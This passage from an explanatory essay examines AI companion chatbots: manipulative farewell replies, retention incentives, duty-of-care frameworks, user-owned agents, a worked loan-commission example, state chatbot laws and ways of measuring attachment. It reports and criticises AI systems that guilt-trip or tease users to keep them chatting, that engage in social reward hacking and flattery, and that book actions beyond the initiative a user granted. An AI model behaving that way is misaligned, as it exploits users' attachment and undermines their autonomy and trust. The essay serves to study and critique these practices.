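Defenders of the industry reply that companies that manipulate their users will lose them. The last of the farewell experiments supports this. A chatbot that claimed to need the user raised the average intention to quit from 46 to 70, and one that pretended to hold the user back raised it to 74. Both tactics also made people more inclined to warn others about the app and to think the company deserved to be sued. One participant in the first experiment posted a screenshot of the chatbot's reply on Reddit, where other people called such replies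 clingy and possessive.

Chai's own results also suggest this, since replies that users didn't want to replace improved retention more than replies that prolonged the conversation. Flourish shows that a companion can let users leave. On this view, companies that use these tactics are acting against their own interest, and competition will correct the mistake.

How far this argument holds depends partly on how the company earns its money. Suppose a manipulative tactic gets Ruth to send 500 messages a month instead of 400, but lowers her chance of staying each month from 90% to 88%, and each message costs the company half a cent in computing. If the company charges $10 a month and shows no ads, her expected value to it falls from $80 to $62.50. If it charges nothing and earns one cent in advertising per message, her expected value rises from $20 to $20.83. As this invented example shows, a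 company funded by advertising can profit from a tactic that drives users away.

The reply also fails for the subtler tactics. Hinting at something the user would miss ("one more thing") produced by far the most messages, with no detectable increase in the intention to quit. Complaining that the user was leaving too soon didn't significantly increase it either. These two tactics accounted for about half of the manipulative replies in the audit. Competition therefore gives companies no reason to stop using such hints, though it might well eliminate replies like "I exist solely for you".

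The people who rated their intention to quit were also reading about an imaginary app, so they had nothing to lose by leaving it. Ten of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants were still in their relationships. One was the woman whose companion kept demanding reassurance. She had been with it for more than a year, and had also argued with it about how it turned every subject to sex. A sample recruited this way will include many people who stayed, but her case shows how attachment can keep someone with a product they have good reason to leave.

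Flourish gives the defence only limited support. The researchers included it as a contrast to apps designed for retention, so it shows that restraint is possible but gives little indication of how many companies practise it. The audit also didn't compare how long people stayed with each app. A company could test the defence properly by giving half of its new users a plain goodbye, counting how many in each half remained after a year, and asking those who stayed whether they were glad they had.

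## The case for relationships bound by duties to the user

Advocates of the fifth view think it is acceptable for an AI system to remember its users, and for users to grow fond of it, as long as the company behind it accepts certain duties towards them. They want something similar to the rules for doctors. Doctors earn more when patients come back, and they learn things about their patients that they could exploit. Few people would give up regular doctors for these reasons, and the law and the profession instead require doctors to act in the patient's interest.

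### Four conditions for an appropriate relationship

*The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) starts from what makes relationships between people acceptable. It takes four values from medical ethics, virtue ethics and care ethics and treats them as a minimum, leaving users free to decide what kind of relationship they want beyond that. The breaches in the table are invented examples.

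| Value | What it requires | How Ruth's guitar assistant could breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | The burdens don't consistently outweigh the benefits | It teaches her a hand position that injures her wrist |
| Flourishing | She has room to become the person she wants to be | It praises everything she plays, so she stops improving |
| Autonomy | She makes informed choices, free from control by others | It says it missed her, and she stays up late to comfort it |
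| Care | The stronger party takes responsibility for the weaker one's needs | The company drops the lessons she relies on without warning |

The right behaviour also depends on the role. We expect a therapist to keep secrets and a shopkeeper to know little about us. A general assistant has no fixed role, so it is hard to decide which norms apply. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a young person who uses an AI tutor to learn coding and starts confiding in it.

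Their most important point is that these relationships always have a third party, the developer. They assume an assistant has no feelings and can only imitate care, so the duty of care has to fall on the developer. The developer also has much more power than the user. A friend who lets Ruth down has to face her anger, but her anger doesn't hurt an assistant, and the developer can change the assistant with little risk to itself.

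A visually impaired person might turn down a place on a support programme because an assistant already guides them around the city. If the company then discontinues that feature, the person has neither. Manzini and colleagues conclude that developers who let people become dependent should at least reduce the harm when they withdraw a service. Developers should also consult experts on the needs they claim to meet, or stay out of areas where they lack competence.

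The six researchers recommend that developers test for emotional dependence before release, never design for it, and learn from therapists, who combine friendliness with professional distance. They compare developers' duties with those of doctors and therapists but do not say that the same rules apply. Five of the six worked at Google, which makes assistants of this kind. The recommendations include no penalty for a company that ignores them.

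Three of them returned to the subject in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025). They say that agents should complement human relationships instead of replacing them, and that companies should be clear about how long a system will last.

### When the system changes what the user wants

Respecting Ruth's wishes is harder if the assistant has helped to shape them. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want, usually treats those wants as fixed. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that this assumption fails in a lasting relationship. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning a system with a person's goals while accounting for how the two influence each other.

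Suppose Ruth rates a guitar lesson 8 out of 10 and a chat 5 in January. By June, after months of pleasant conversation with the assistant, she rates a lesson 5 and a chat 9. If the assistant has switched from lessons to chats, its average rating has risen from 8 to 9, but by her January standards it has fallen from 8 to 5. The ratings don't show whether she had good reasons for changing her mind or the assistant changed it for her.

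Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues use the term *social reward hacking* for a system's use of social cues to shape what a user wants or believes, in ways that raise the system's short-term reward but harm the user's long-term well-being. The reward might be longer conversations, more disclosure or better ratings. One example is flattery, which training on users' approval can produce even if nobody at the company wanted it.

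They describe three dilemmas, each linked to a basic psychological need:

- Competence: should the system satisfy what the user wants now, or challenge her if that would help her later? Ruth's assistant could write out the chords of a song or make her work them out by ear.
- Autonomy: how can her choices remain her own when the system keeps influencing her preferences? People accept advice more readily from someone they feel close to.
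- Relatedness: how should the comfort of an AI companion be weighed against human relationships? After the quarrel, Ruth could talk to the assistant or call her sister.

The paper doesn't resolve these dilemmas. It suggests adding some deliberate friction, so that users don't lose the skills for the tasks they delegate, and recommends studying real users over time. Kirk's later four-week experiment with other colleagues is one such study.

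### An agent that belongs to the user

Other researchers would rather change who controls the system than rely on a company's good behaviour. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service*, argue that a system can't both be a person's trusted agent and maximise a platform's profit. They say better technology won't resolve this conflict, because "a more capable model is not a more benevolent model." They want each person to own and control an agent that runs on their own phone or computer. The user would set its goals and limits, and online services would supply only what the device lacks, such as current prices, booking and payment.

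The process has six steps:

1. The agent collects information that no single platform has, such as activity across apps, notifications, calendar entries and location. It condenses this into a short description of the user's situation, and gradually turns repeated experience into lasting preferences.
2. The user states a goal. The agent breaks it into steps, asks about anything unclear, and decides which steps need outside help.
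3. The agent sends a structured request to services in the cloud. This contains the goal and the limits that a service needs in order to answer, while the raw personal data stays on the device.
4. The cloud services search their stock and return several options, with reasons and trade-offs in a form that the agent can check.
5. On the device, the agent removes options that break the user's private rules and re-ranks the rest using preferences it hasn't shared. It asks the user to confirm anything sensitive.
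6. The agent completes the purchase or booking through the cloud and stores the result on the device.

When Ruth wants a guitar teacher, for example, the operators of the teachers' website learn that someone wants a beginner's lesson on a weekday evening for under $40, but not that she is free on Tuesdays because she has stopped seeing her sister.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues present this as a proposal and haven't tested the whole system with users. They argue that it has become practical because small language models now run well on phones.

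### A profile the user can read and correct

An agent serves Ruth badly if its picture of her is wrong. In a conventional recommender, that picture consists largely of numbers that she can't read. She can click "less of this", but she can't find out why the system showed it to her. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, propose replacing the hidden profile with a layer of statements that the user can inspect and change. It would cover temporary wishes as well as lasting facts, and record where each statement came from, where it applies and how long it lasts. Part of Ruth's might look like this:

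| Statement | Where it came from | Where it applies | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has small hands | Ruth said so | Choosing instruments | Never |
| Wants no sad songs | Ruth said so | Music | In a week |
| Is behind on her rent | Inferred from a conversation | Money | When Ruth corrects it |

Ruth deletes the last line because the rent in that conversation was her sister's. If the profile had been hidden from her, the mistake might have affected the offers she saw for years.

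Deleting the line may not be enough. Liu and colleagues expect systems to keep using numerical representations for searching and matching, so engineers would have to make sure a correction reaches those too. The platforms would also keep their own profiles of her. A complete, readable account of someone's life is more dangerous in the wrong hands than scattered logs, so Liu and colleagues want users to be able to control who sees each part and withdraw permission. Without such controls, being able to take the profile to another provider would help users little.

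### Ruth asks for a loan

After two years of lessons, Ruth wants a handmade guitar that costs $6,000. She asks her assistant, which she has come to trust, to recommend a three-year loan with payments of no more than $200 a month. For a loan of $P$ at a monthly interest rate $i$ over $n$ months, the monthly payment is

$$\frac{P\,i}{1-(1+i)^{-n}}$$

In this invented case, two lenders meet her limit, and one of them pays a commission to the company that provides the assistant.

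| | Loan A | Loan B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly interest rate | 9% | 12% |
| Monthly payment | $190.80 | $199.29 |
| Total repaid | $6,869 | $7,174 |
| Commission to the provider | $0 | $200 |

Loan B costs Ruth $305 more and earns the provider $200.

Under Manzini and colleagues' conditions, benefit requires the assistant to recommend A over B. Autonomy requires it to tell the user about the commission before she chooses, and not to use her affection to persuade her. Care requires the provider to involve people who understand consumer credit, or not to give this advice at all. Flourishing raises the question of whether she should borrow. If she said last spring that she wanted to get out of debt, the assistant should probably remind her, even though the provider earns nothing if she keeps her old guitar.

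The four conditions don't settle whether the provider may accept the commission. Disclosure would allow it, but a strict duty of loyalty would rule it out, because the provider would still gain from giving her worse advice.

Liu and colleagues set out conditions under which users are more likely to accept commercial content. The user must be able to see what is sponsored and to tell which offers qualified on merit and which were promoted for money. Sponsorship must not override her limits, and enforceable rules must cover disclosure, fairness and redress. Both loans cost less than $200 a month, so an assistant could put B first, label it as sponsored and arguably meet all of these conditions. To prevent this, Ruth would have to add that she wants the lowest total cost, because limits protect users only on the points they think to specify.

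An agent that Ruth owned would already have data from her banking app showing what she can afford, and could keep it on her phone. It would ask several lenders for offers, calculate each offer's total cost on the device, choose A and ask her to confirm. She would still have to prove her identity and income, but only to the lender she chose.

Even here, the agent's provider could end up earning commission. Platforms may refuse to deal with agents that take away their direct contact with customers, so Zhang, Lv and colleagues propose that agents and platforms share revenue. If lender B shares more than lender A, the provider again has a conflict of interest. An equal fee from every lender would remove the reason to favour B, but the provider would still earn more if Ruth borrowed than if she didn't. Charging Ruth directly for the agent and taking nothing from lenders would solve both problems.

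### Laws on companion chatbots

Lawmakers have started with companion chatbots and focused mainly on children. By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on these chatbots, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help.

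Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) shows how the details differ between California, Oregon and Washington. The table adds New York, from Knobbe Martens' *State Spotlight*, and details of Washington's ban on manipulation, from IAPP's *A view from DC*.

| State and start date | Notice that it is an AI | Reminders to take a break | Rules on manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, November 2025 | At the start and every three hours | None | None |
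| California, January 2026 | If a reasonable person could be misled; every three hours for known minors | Every three hours for known minors | None |
| Oregon, January 2027 | If a reasonable person would think it human; always for minors | Every three hours for minors | Limits on designs that maximise engagement |
| Washington, January 2027 | At the start and every three hours; hourly for minors | None | For minors, no romantic bonding and no requests for purchases to keep the relationship going |

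Users can sue under California's AI companion law, but only the attorney general can enforce New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. California's law may also cover tutors and general assistants, because it applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Oregon's applies only to systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue.

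California added stricter rules for minors in September 2026 with Adam's Law, named after a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that the law limits minors' time with chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that companies must either establish every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. On the same day, the governor signed a law affecting recommenders. It requires social media companies either to switch off features such as endless scrolling and automatic playback for children under 16 or to bar those children.

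The European Union relies on more general rules. Its AI Act of 2024 requires providers to make clear that people are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, but doesn't require breaks. Since February 2025, it has also banned AI systems from using manipulative techniques or exploiting weaknesses, such as those due to age or disability, where this is likely to cause significant harm. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the company had no measures to verify users' ages, as Manzini and colleagues note.

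In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that offered adults much broader protection. The draft required providers to let users leave easily and to remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use. It required a guardian's consent before a provider offered emotional companionship to a minor. It also barred providers from designing services with the goal of addicting users or replacing their social lives.

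The American laws fall far short of Manzini and colleagues' four conditions. California's law doesn't require an AI companion to remind an adult to stop, even if she talks to it for two hours every night. Nor does it prevent the companion from responding to her goodbye by hinting that she will miss out on something. Telling people they are talking to an AI also does little to limit attachment, because most already know. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people who knew they were chatting with an AI still felt less lonely afterwards.

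### Whether anyone can check that a company keeps its duties

These laws focus on notices and reminders partly because inspectors can count them. Nobody can inspect a chatbot and establish that it supports its users' flourishing, so a company could promise that support, change nothing, and nobody could prove it had broken its promise.

Defenders can reply that regulators could judge companies as courts judge doctors, by whether they took reasonable care rather than whether every patient recovered. Colorado is trying this with a law that, from 2027, requires "reasonable measures" to stop chatbots from simulating emotional dependence with minors or isolating them from real-world support. Under draft rules described by Tobey and colleagues, the state's attorney general would consider which safeguards were available, how well they worked, and whether the company had tested its product, monitored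 it and fixed problems. The risk is that companies will document their precautions thoroughly while their products still harm users.

Some duties are also much easier to test than flourishing. A regulator could send an assistant 2,000 loan requests like Ruth's and attach a commission to the more expensive loan in a random half of them. If the assistant recommended that loan in 10% of cases without a commission and 16% with one, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Regulators could therefore enforce a duty not to sell biased advice well before any duty to help people flourish.

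A company that takes flourishing seriously may also become paternalistic. Ruth may want the guitar more than she wants to be free of debt, and it's her money. Manzini and colleagues answer that assistants should support self-improvement only for users who want it. With an inspectable profile, Ruth could tell the assistant that she wants this support, for instance by asking it to remind her of her debts before she borrows. But she could delete that instruction on the day she sees the guitar, unless she had also asked for a delay before such changes take effect.

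### Whose model the agent runs on

Even if Ruth owns her agent, someone else probably supplies its language model. That supplier can influence which lenders the agent contacts and which option it treats as the default. Zhang, Lv and colleagues warn that the agent's provider could become the new gatekeeper. Some of them work at Huawei, which makes phones and would be well placed to provide such agents.

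They respond that users must be able to inspect and override the agent's preferences, and to change provider without losing their personal data. Inspecting a list of preferences won't reveal a bias inside the model. But the agent can use ordinary code instead of the model for some tasks, such as calculating the total cost of a loan, and Ruth can check the sum herself. She can't check whether the cloud service left out an offer, though asking several competing services would make such omissions less likely.

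Ownership also doesn't prevent unintended harm. If developers trained the model on people's approval, it may flatter Ruth as much on her own phone as on a company's servers. She would still need someone to test whether it encourages emotional dependence, which is hard when its conversations never leave her device.

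## How a relationship with a system is measured

To test whether an assistant encourages emotional dependence, researchers must first define dependence and decide how to detect it. They can count how often and how long people use a system, ask people how they feel about it, or study what users and systems do and write. These methods can give different answers about the same person. For example, Ruth might open her guitar assistant every day, describe it in a survey as just a tool, and tell it things she has told nobody else.

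### Retention and engagement over time

Companies already have records of use, so these are the cheapest measures. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Is All You Need*, define two of them for tests on the Chai app. They give a random group of $N$ new users the same chatbot. If $S(k)$ of those users talk to it on the $k$th day after joining, the retention rate is

$$R(k) = \frac{S(k)}{N}$$

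If 1,000 people join and 140 of them use the app on day 30, retention on that day is 14%. Someone who used it on days 29 and 31 but not on day 30 doesn't count.

Lu and colleagues describe engagement as the average time spent per visiting user, but their formula gives the share of the original group that is active within a short window around time $t$. Users who have left stay in the denominator, so the figure falls both when users leave and when the remaining users talk less.

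They found that engagement falls roughly according to

$$E(t) = a\,t^{g}$$

where $a$ is the level on day 1 and $g$, a negative number, sets how fast it declines. Suppose system A has $a = 0.50$ and $g = -0.5$, while system B has $a = 0.40$ and $g = -0.3$. If $E$ is the share of the original users who are active on a given day, the two compare as follows.

| Day | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
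| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The curves cross at $t = (0.50/0.40)^{1/0.2} = 1.25^5$, or just after day 3. A company that stopped its test after two days would choose A. Over the whole month, though, the average user would be active on 4.8 days with A and 5.9 with B.

One of the models tested at Chai behaved like B. It started with lower retention than the other models but lost users more slowly. Lu and colleagues report all their results relative to a control group, because a holiday or a burst of publicity changes everyone's use of the app.

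Retention curves flatten over time. System A loses 29% of its active users between days 1 and 2 but under 2% between days 29 and 30. A curve can flatten like this even if no user becomes more attached, because the users most likely to leave tend to go first. Suppose 80 of 100 new users each have a 50% chance of leaving on any day, and the other 20 each have a 5% chance. The group loses 41% of its members on the first day. After a week, almost all of the remaining users are from the group of 20, and the daily loss is down to 7%, although no user's chance of leaving has changed.

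### Long sessions with Zo

A user can also talk for a long time without coming back often. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) examines the complete chat logs of 2,000 people who talked to Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that ran from 2016 to 2019. Zo played a hip 21-year-old woman and remembered little beyond a few keywords. At least three judges read each log and assigned the user a main motive. An exchange is one message from the user and one reply, and a session ends when the user sends nothing for 30 minutes. The table gives averages for four of the seven motives.

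| Main motive | Exchanges per session | Sessions per week | Sessions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual or romantic talk | 24.1 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| Trolling | 18.9 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| Companionship | 18.5 | 1.5 | 8.8 |
| Games and other set skills | 7.5 | 0.8 | 3.3 |

Users who had the longest sessions with the chatbot Zo returned less often than users who wanted company. The same pattern holds among the subgroups that Brinkman and Grudin describe in detail. People who treated Zo as a girlfriend had the longest sessions, at 40.4 exchanges, but they had 10.2 sessions in total, compared with 12.2 for those who treated it as a friend. Longer sessions didn't always go with fewer visits, since people who came for games had both the shortest sessions and the fewest. But a company that optimised Zo for session length would have favoured a different group of users from one that optimised it for return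 visits.

Trolls who were trying to trick Zo into saying something offensive that they could post online had sessions as long as those of people looking for a companion. Some users returned just to swear at Zo, and continued even after it stopped replying. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* similarly points out that, among friendlier users, the same amount of use can reflect casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or a central role in how someone copes with distress.

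### Asking people how they feel

Surveys can distinguish these cases if people know the answer and are willing to give it. Researchers have borrowed many of the survey questions from studies of other relationships. The wording below is simplified.

| Measure | Typical question | Usual range | Where the questions come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alliance | Do you and your adviser trust each other? | 1–7 | Psychotherapy |
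| Parasocial interaction | Would you miss talking to it? | 1–5 | Studies of television viewers |
| Closeness | Which pair of overlapping circles best shows the two of you? | 1–7 | Studies of couples and friends |
| Separation distress | How sad were you when this week's conversations ended? | 0–100 | A four-week chatbot trial |
| Perceived understanding | Did it seem aware of your thoughts and feelings? | 0–100 | The same trial |
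| Reliance | Did you want to discuss problems with it between sessions? | 0–100 | The same trial |
| Dependence | Have you tried to cut back and failed? | Varies | Studies of internet, smartphone and social media addiction |

Validating a scale means showing that it measures what it is meant to measure in the kind of people who will answer it. Psychologists developed the first three for human relationships or for audiences. A parasocial relationship, as Hwang and colleagues explain, originally meant a viewer's one-sided tie to someone on television, who could not reply. A chatbot does reply, so it isn't clear that the old questions still mean the same thing. When Ikeda and Ishikawa gave Lita's nine users a questionnaire that included a seven-item parasocial scale, several of its scales had low internal consistency, meaning that people's answers to questions meant to measure the same thing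 didn't agree well. With only nine people, it is hard to tell whether the questions or the small sample caused this.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, shown in the table, the measure of separation distress passed at least one check on people using AI. At the end of the month, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. Those who did had reported an average distress of 65.6 out of 100, compared with 35.9 for those who didn't, so the rating predicts a behavior. This result is useful but falls well short of validating the scale among people who have had a companion for years.

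Ratings of closeness to a system are easier to interpret when people also rate their human relationships. An article from Harvard describes a study in which Replika users rated their AI companion as closer than every human relationship except one with a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant rated it below their human relationships. Such comparisons measure relative closeness, so a lonely person could rank an AI highly without feeling very close to it.

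Dependence is the hardest of these to measure. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found that researchers either adapt scales for other technology addictions or write their own, and that some of the new scales may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence. Ruth might need her assistant to tune her guitar or to calm down after a quarrel. She would agree with "I would struggle without it" in both cases, but only the second is emotional dependence.

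The underlying theories also differ. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* identifies six studies of psychological and emotional dependence on AI. One applies a theory of love in which intimacy, passion and commitment lead to dependence, while another links dependence to low self-esteem, social anxiety and a wish to escape. Scores for "dependence" from two studies can therefore measure different things.

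Hwang and colleagues take several criteria from addiction research. Salience means that the activity dominates someone's thinking and behaviour. Tolerance means needing more of it to get the same effect, and withdrawal means feeling bad when it stops. If Ruth once felt better after ten minutes of chat and now needs an hour, that could be tolerance, or her problems could be worse.

### Where people's answers go wrong

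People may not recognise how they use an assistant. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study in which 92.9% of users showed companionship-style behaviour in their conversation logs, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. Some of the gap may come from a broad definition of such behaviour, since someone who jokes with a chatbot or tells it about a bad day may reasonably not think of it as company. But a survey question about companionship alone would still have missed most of this behaviour.

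Users are even less able to report accurately on the system itself. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a warm manner made the model seem to know people better than it did. Among people whose model had no access to their earlier chats, those with a relationship-seeking model rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a distant one did. People could still tell whether the model had access to earlier chats, rating its memory at 83.6 out of 100 when it did and 33.0 when it didn't.

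Lita's users made a similar mistake. They rated how well it understood their interests at about the midpoint of the scale, while the software had discarded 73.6% of what it observed about their habits. Ikeda and Ishikawa propose checking each of a companion's claims about itself against both users' ratings and the system's own records, and classifying it as supported, contradicted or unresolved. Users agreed much more readily with descriptions of Lita's style than with claims about its relationship with them. They could judge its style from its messages, but they needed access to the code to tell whether it had built up a picture of them. Only the operator, or a researcher with the operator's permission, can do the full audit.

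### Goodbyes and disclosures

Behaviour can reveal attachment without self-reports. Kirk and colleagues gave participants the option of saying goodbye to the model, and made doing so time-consuming because a choice that takes time is harder to fake than a rating. After a month of conversations, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to a model only once, which implies a rate of roughly 28% among the latter.

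A goodbye is an imperfect measure of affection. Many people say it out of politeness, as the 28% figure indicates. Farewells were also unusually common among people who had talked to the coldest version of the model, and 15.8% of them felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions. They may have hoped for some warmth at the end.

Self-disclosure is another possible sign of a bond, since people usually confide more as they grow closer. Hwang and colleagues distinguish its amount, depth and honesty. If Ruth writes 500 words about her strumming, she discloses a lot but nothing intimate, while "I haven't spoken to my sister since May" is much deeper in eight words. A program that judged intimacy by word count would rate the longer message higher, so researchers need people or a language model to judge how intimate each message is. Honesty is even harder to measure, because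 researchers can't tell from a log what Ruth left out.

Disclosure to an AI may not indicate closeness. Participants in the four-week trial averaged 68.2 out of 100 for comfort with sharing personal information, but between 41.9 and 49.5 on the other three attachment measures. People may confide in a machine because they don't expect it to judge them or gossip, whether or not they feel attached to it.

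### Trust over simulated days

One sign of trust in an assistant that acts on its user's behalf is how much the user lets it do alone. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels, in which an agent prepares material in the background, suggests an action for approval, or carries it out without asking. If Ruth used to let her assistant book guitar lessons on its own and now insists on approving each booking, she probably trusts it less, even if she has never said so.

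Oh and colleagues built a test called Proactivity-Gym. It has ten scenarios, each covering seven to ten simulated days, and three simulated users per scenario who differ in how much initiative they want the agent to take. Events during those days change what the user needs, and the user's reactions affect what happens next. This lets researchers observe how an early mistake affects later days, which they can't do by grading a single reply.

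One study tested 23 agents, each a different combination of a model and the software that runs it. Language models scored how much the user would trust each agent. The scores mostly followed how well the agent did its tasks, and depended fairly little on whether it had taken more initiative than the user wanted.

People reacted differently in a separate study based on scenarios. The 30 participants' trust fell sharply after the agent overstepped once, even when the result was correct, and didn't necessarily recover when the agent returned to the level of initiative they preferred. If an assistant books Ruth a good lesson without permission, an AI judge may count that as a success, while she may see it as a reason to change her settings. Thirty people are too few to estimate the size of the effect in general, but the result is a good reason not to rely on simulated users alone.

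### How far a model invites a bond

Researchers can also test the system before anyone has formed a relationship with it. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to each of 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.1, a language model, scored the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behaviour. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points for each later year of release.

A test like this is quick to repeat, and a regulator could run it on every new model. However, it measures whether a model encourages a relationship, not whether users form one. It is also a poor substitute for observing a companion after months of use, when its character may depend on the user's instructions and their past conversations. The scores also depend on another language model's judgement of warmth, which may differ from a lonely user's.

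### Attachment and addiction

Many studies call whatever their questionnaires measure "attachment" or "addiction". *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a critical review of 12 original studies of robots and chatbots, ten of them peer-reviewed. The review, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo and published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, concluded that these studies establish neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction.

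In attachment theory, which began with infants and their carers, an attachment figure serves four functions:

- Proximity: the person wants to stay close to the figure.
- Safe haven: the person turns to it when distressed.
- Secure base: its support gives the person the confidence to explore.
- Separation distress: the person is upset when parted from it.

Ruth would meet the second condition if she opened the assistant after the quarrel with her sister. She would meet the third if knowing that she could talk to it afterwards gave her the courage to play at an open-mic night. Liking the assistant or using it every day would not meet any of the conditions.

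By this standard, even Kirk and colleagues' measures are incomplete. They include separation distress, and their questions about reliance come close to measuring a safe haven, but none of their four attachment measures covers a secure base. High scores on all four therefore wouldn't show whether the AI makes people more confident elsewhere in their lives or gives them a reason to stay at home.

*Human-AI attachment* presents evidence for the other side. Some researchers argue that a person has a robust attachment to an AI if they seek it out when upset, consistently find comfort in it and are significantly distressed by separation. Studies have found this behaviour among users of some applications, including Replika. The two sides therefore disagree about how many of the four functions a relationship must serve to count as attachment, and about how well existing studies have measured them.

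A relationship can also matter without amounting to attachment. In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) compare chatbots with what psychologists know about close relationships. They accept that people and chatbots can influence each other and have frequent, varied conversations over time, as people in close relationships typically do. This is roughly how Bickmore and Picard defined a relationship, and it requires much less than attachment theory does.

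To be addicted to a chatbot, a person must lose control over their use, let it crowd out other priorities, or continue despite conflict and real harm. Relying on it for reassurance isn't enough. If Ruth chats for two hours every evening, enjoys it and still gets to work on time, her use is a hobby rather than an addiction. The diagnosis becomes more plausible if she keeps trying to stop, fails, and loses her job. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, similarly question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept.

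Many questionnaires cover loss of control. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a study whose scale included trying and failing to cut back. But a survey at a single point in time can't show whether the AI caused the problem, and someone who reports failing to cut back may have had only the ordinary difficulty most people have in changing a habit.

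The review has weaknesses too. The researchers no longer had the detailed records of their original database search, so they checked each included study against published records. They describe the set as non-exhaustive, and it ends in 2025. It combines research on physical robots, scripted chatbots and modern language models, though the researchers separated these in their analysis. Studies that never measured all four functions can't rule attachment out, so the review's conclusion is best read as "attachment has not been shown".

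### What a sound study needs

People who choose a companion chatbot may already be lonelier than those who don't, so researchers need random assignment to find out how a relationship with one affects people. They can't assign the attachment itself, but they can randomly assign people to chatbots designed to invite more or less affection.

Kirk and colleagues varied how relationship-seeking a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, was by adjusting its internal activity on a scale from −1 (most distant) to +1 (most relationship-seeking). Participants couldn't easily talk the model out of its assigned manner, as they might have if it had been following written instructions. In a test with 297 people before the trial, raising the setting steadily increased relationship-seeking behaviour without making the replies noticeably less coherent. The researchers used five settings instead of two, so they could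 also check whether a higher setting always had a larger effect.

The second requirement is repeated measurement. Participants rated the model after every conversation and answered questions about attachment every week, and the researchers measured their wellbeing at the beginning and end. The appeal of the warmer models shrank during the month, which a single-session study would have missed. Repeated ratings also let researchers track liking (the pleasure of a conversation) separately from wanting (the drive to have another) and see whether the two diverge in the same person.

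A study also needs a comparison group, because people change over a month anyway. Kirk and colleagues had 1,506 other people talk to a model once and return a month later. These people came from the same pool as the main group, but the researchers didn't randomly assign participants to the two studies, so differences between the two groups are weaker evidence than differences between the five settings.

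Few studies combine all of this with records of what people did. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* calls large, longer-term evidence "rare but growing", and cites a randomised trial that collected logs and questionnaires over several weeks. That is still short compared with the relationships of ten months or more that some users describe.

Finally, researchers have to account for the people who drop out. Suppose a study randomly assigns people to a warm or a plain assistant and asks them after three months how satisfied they are, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 76% who stay with the warm one give it an average of 70, and the 95% who stay with the plain one give it 66. The warm assistant appears to have won. But if everyone who left would have given a score of 30, the averages for the full groups are

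$$0.76 \times 70 + 0.24 \times 30 = 60.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.95 \times 66 + 0.05 \times 30 = 64.2$$

and the plain assistant did better.

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 89% of participants completed the month, as did 87% of the single-conversation group. Hwang and colleagues retained 76% of the companion users they followed for four weeks. Researchers can reduce the problems caused by dropout by paying people to answer the final survey even if they have stopped using the system, and by analysing everyone in the group they were originally assigned to. They should also ask people why they left, because someone who gives up on a guitar assistant in week three may have found it irritating or may have learned the song they wanted to play.

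## Whether people who keep coming back are better off

Suppose Ruth has used a guitar assistant every evening for a year. The company that makes it would take this as a sign that it helps her, because she has other ways to spend an evening, knows how the conversations leave her feeling, and could stop at any time. A sceptic would answer that regular use doesn't show that the assistant helps her, since people also return to slot machines every evening.

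Distinguishing liking from wanting helps to test these readings. People usually want what they like, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. If Ruth returns because the assistant is good for her, she should keep enjoying it, and her life should improve in some way that outlasts the conversation. If she returns out of dependence, she may want to talk to it more while enjoying it less and seeing no other improvement in her life.

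Some researchers randomly assign people to use a chatbot, but these people come back because the researchers pay them to. Others follow people who come back by choice, but these people may differ from everyone else to begin with.

### A month of assigned conversations

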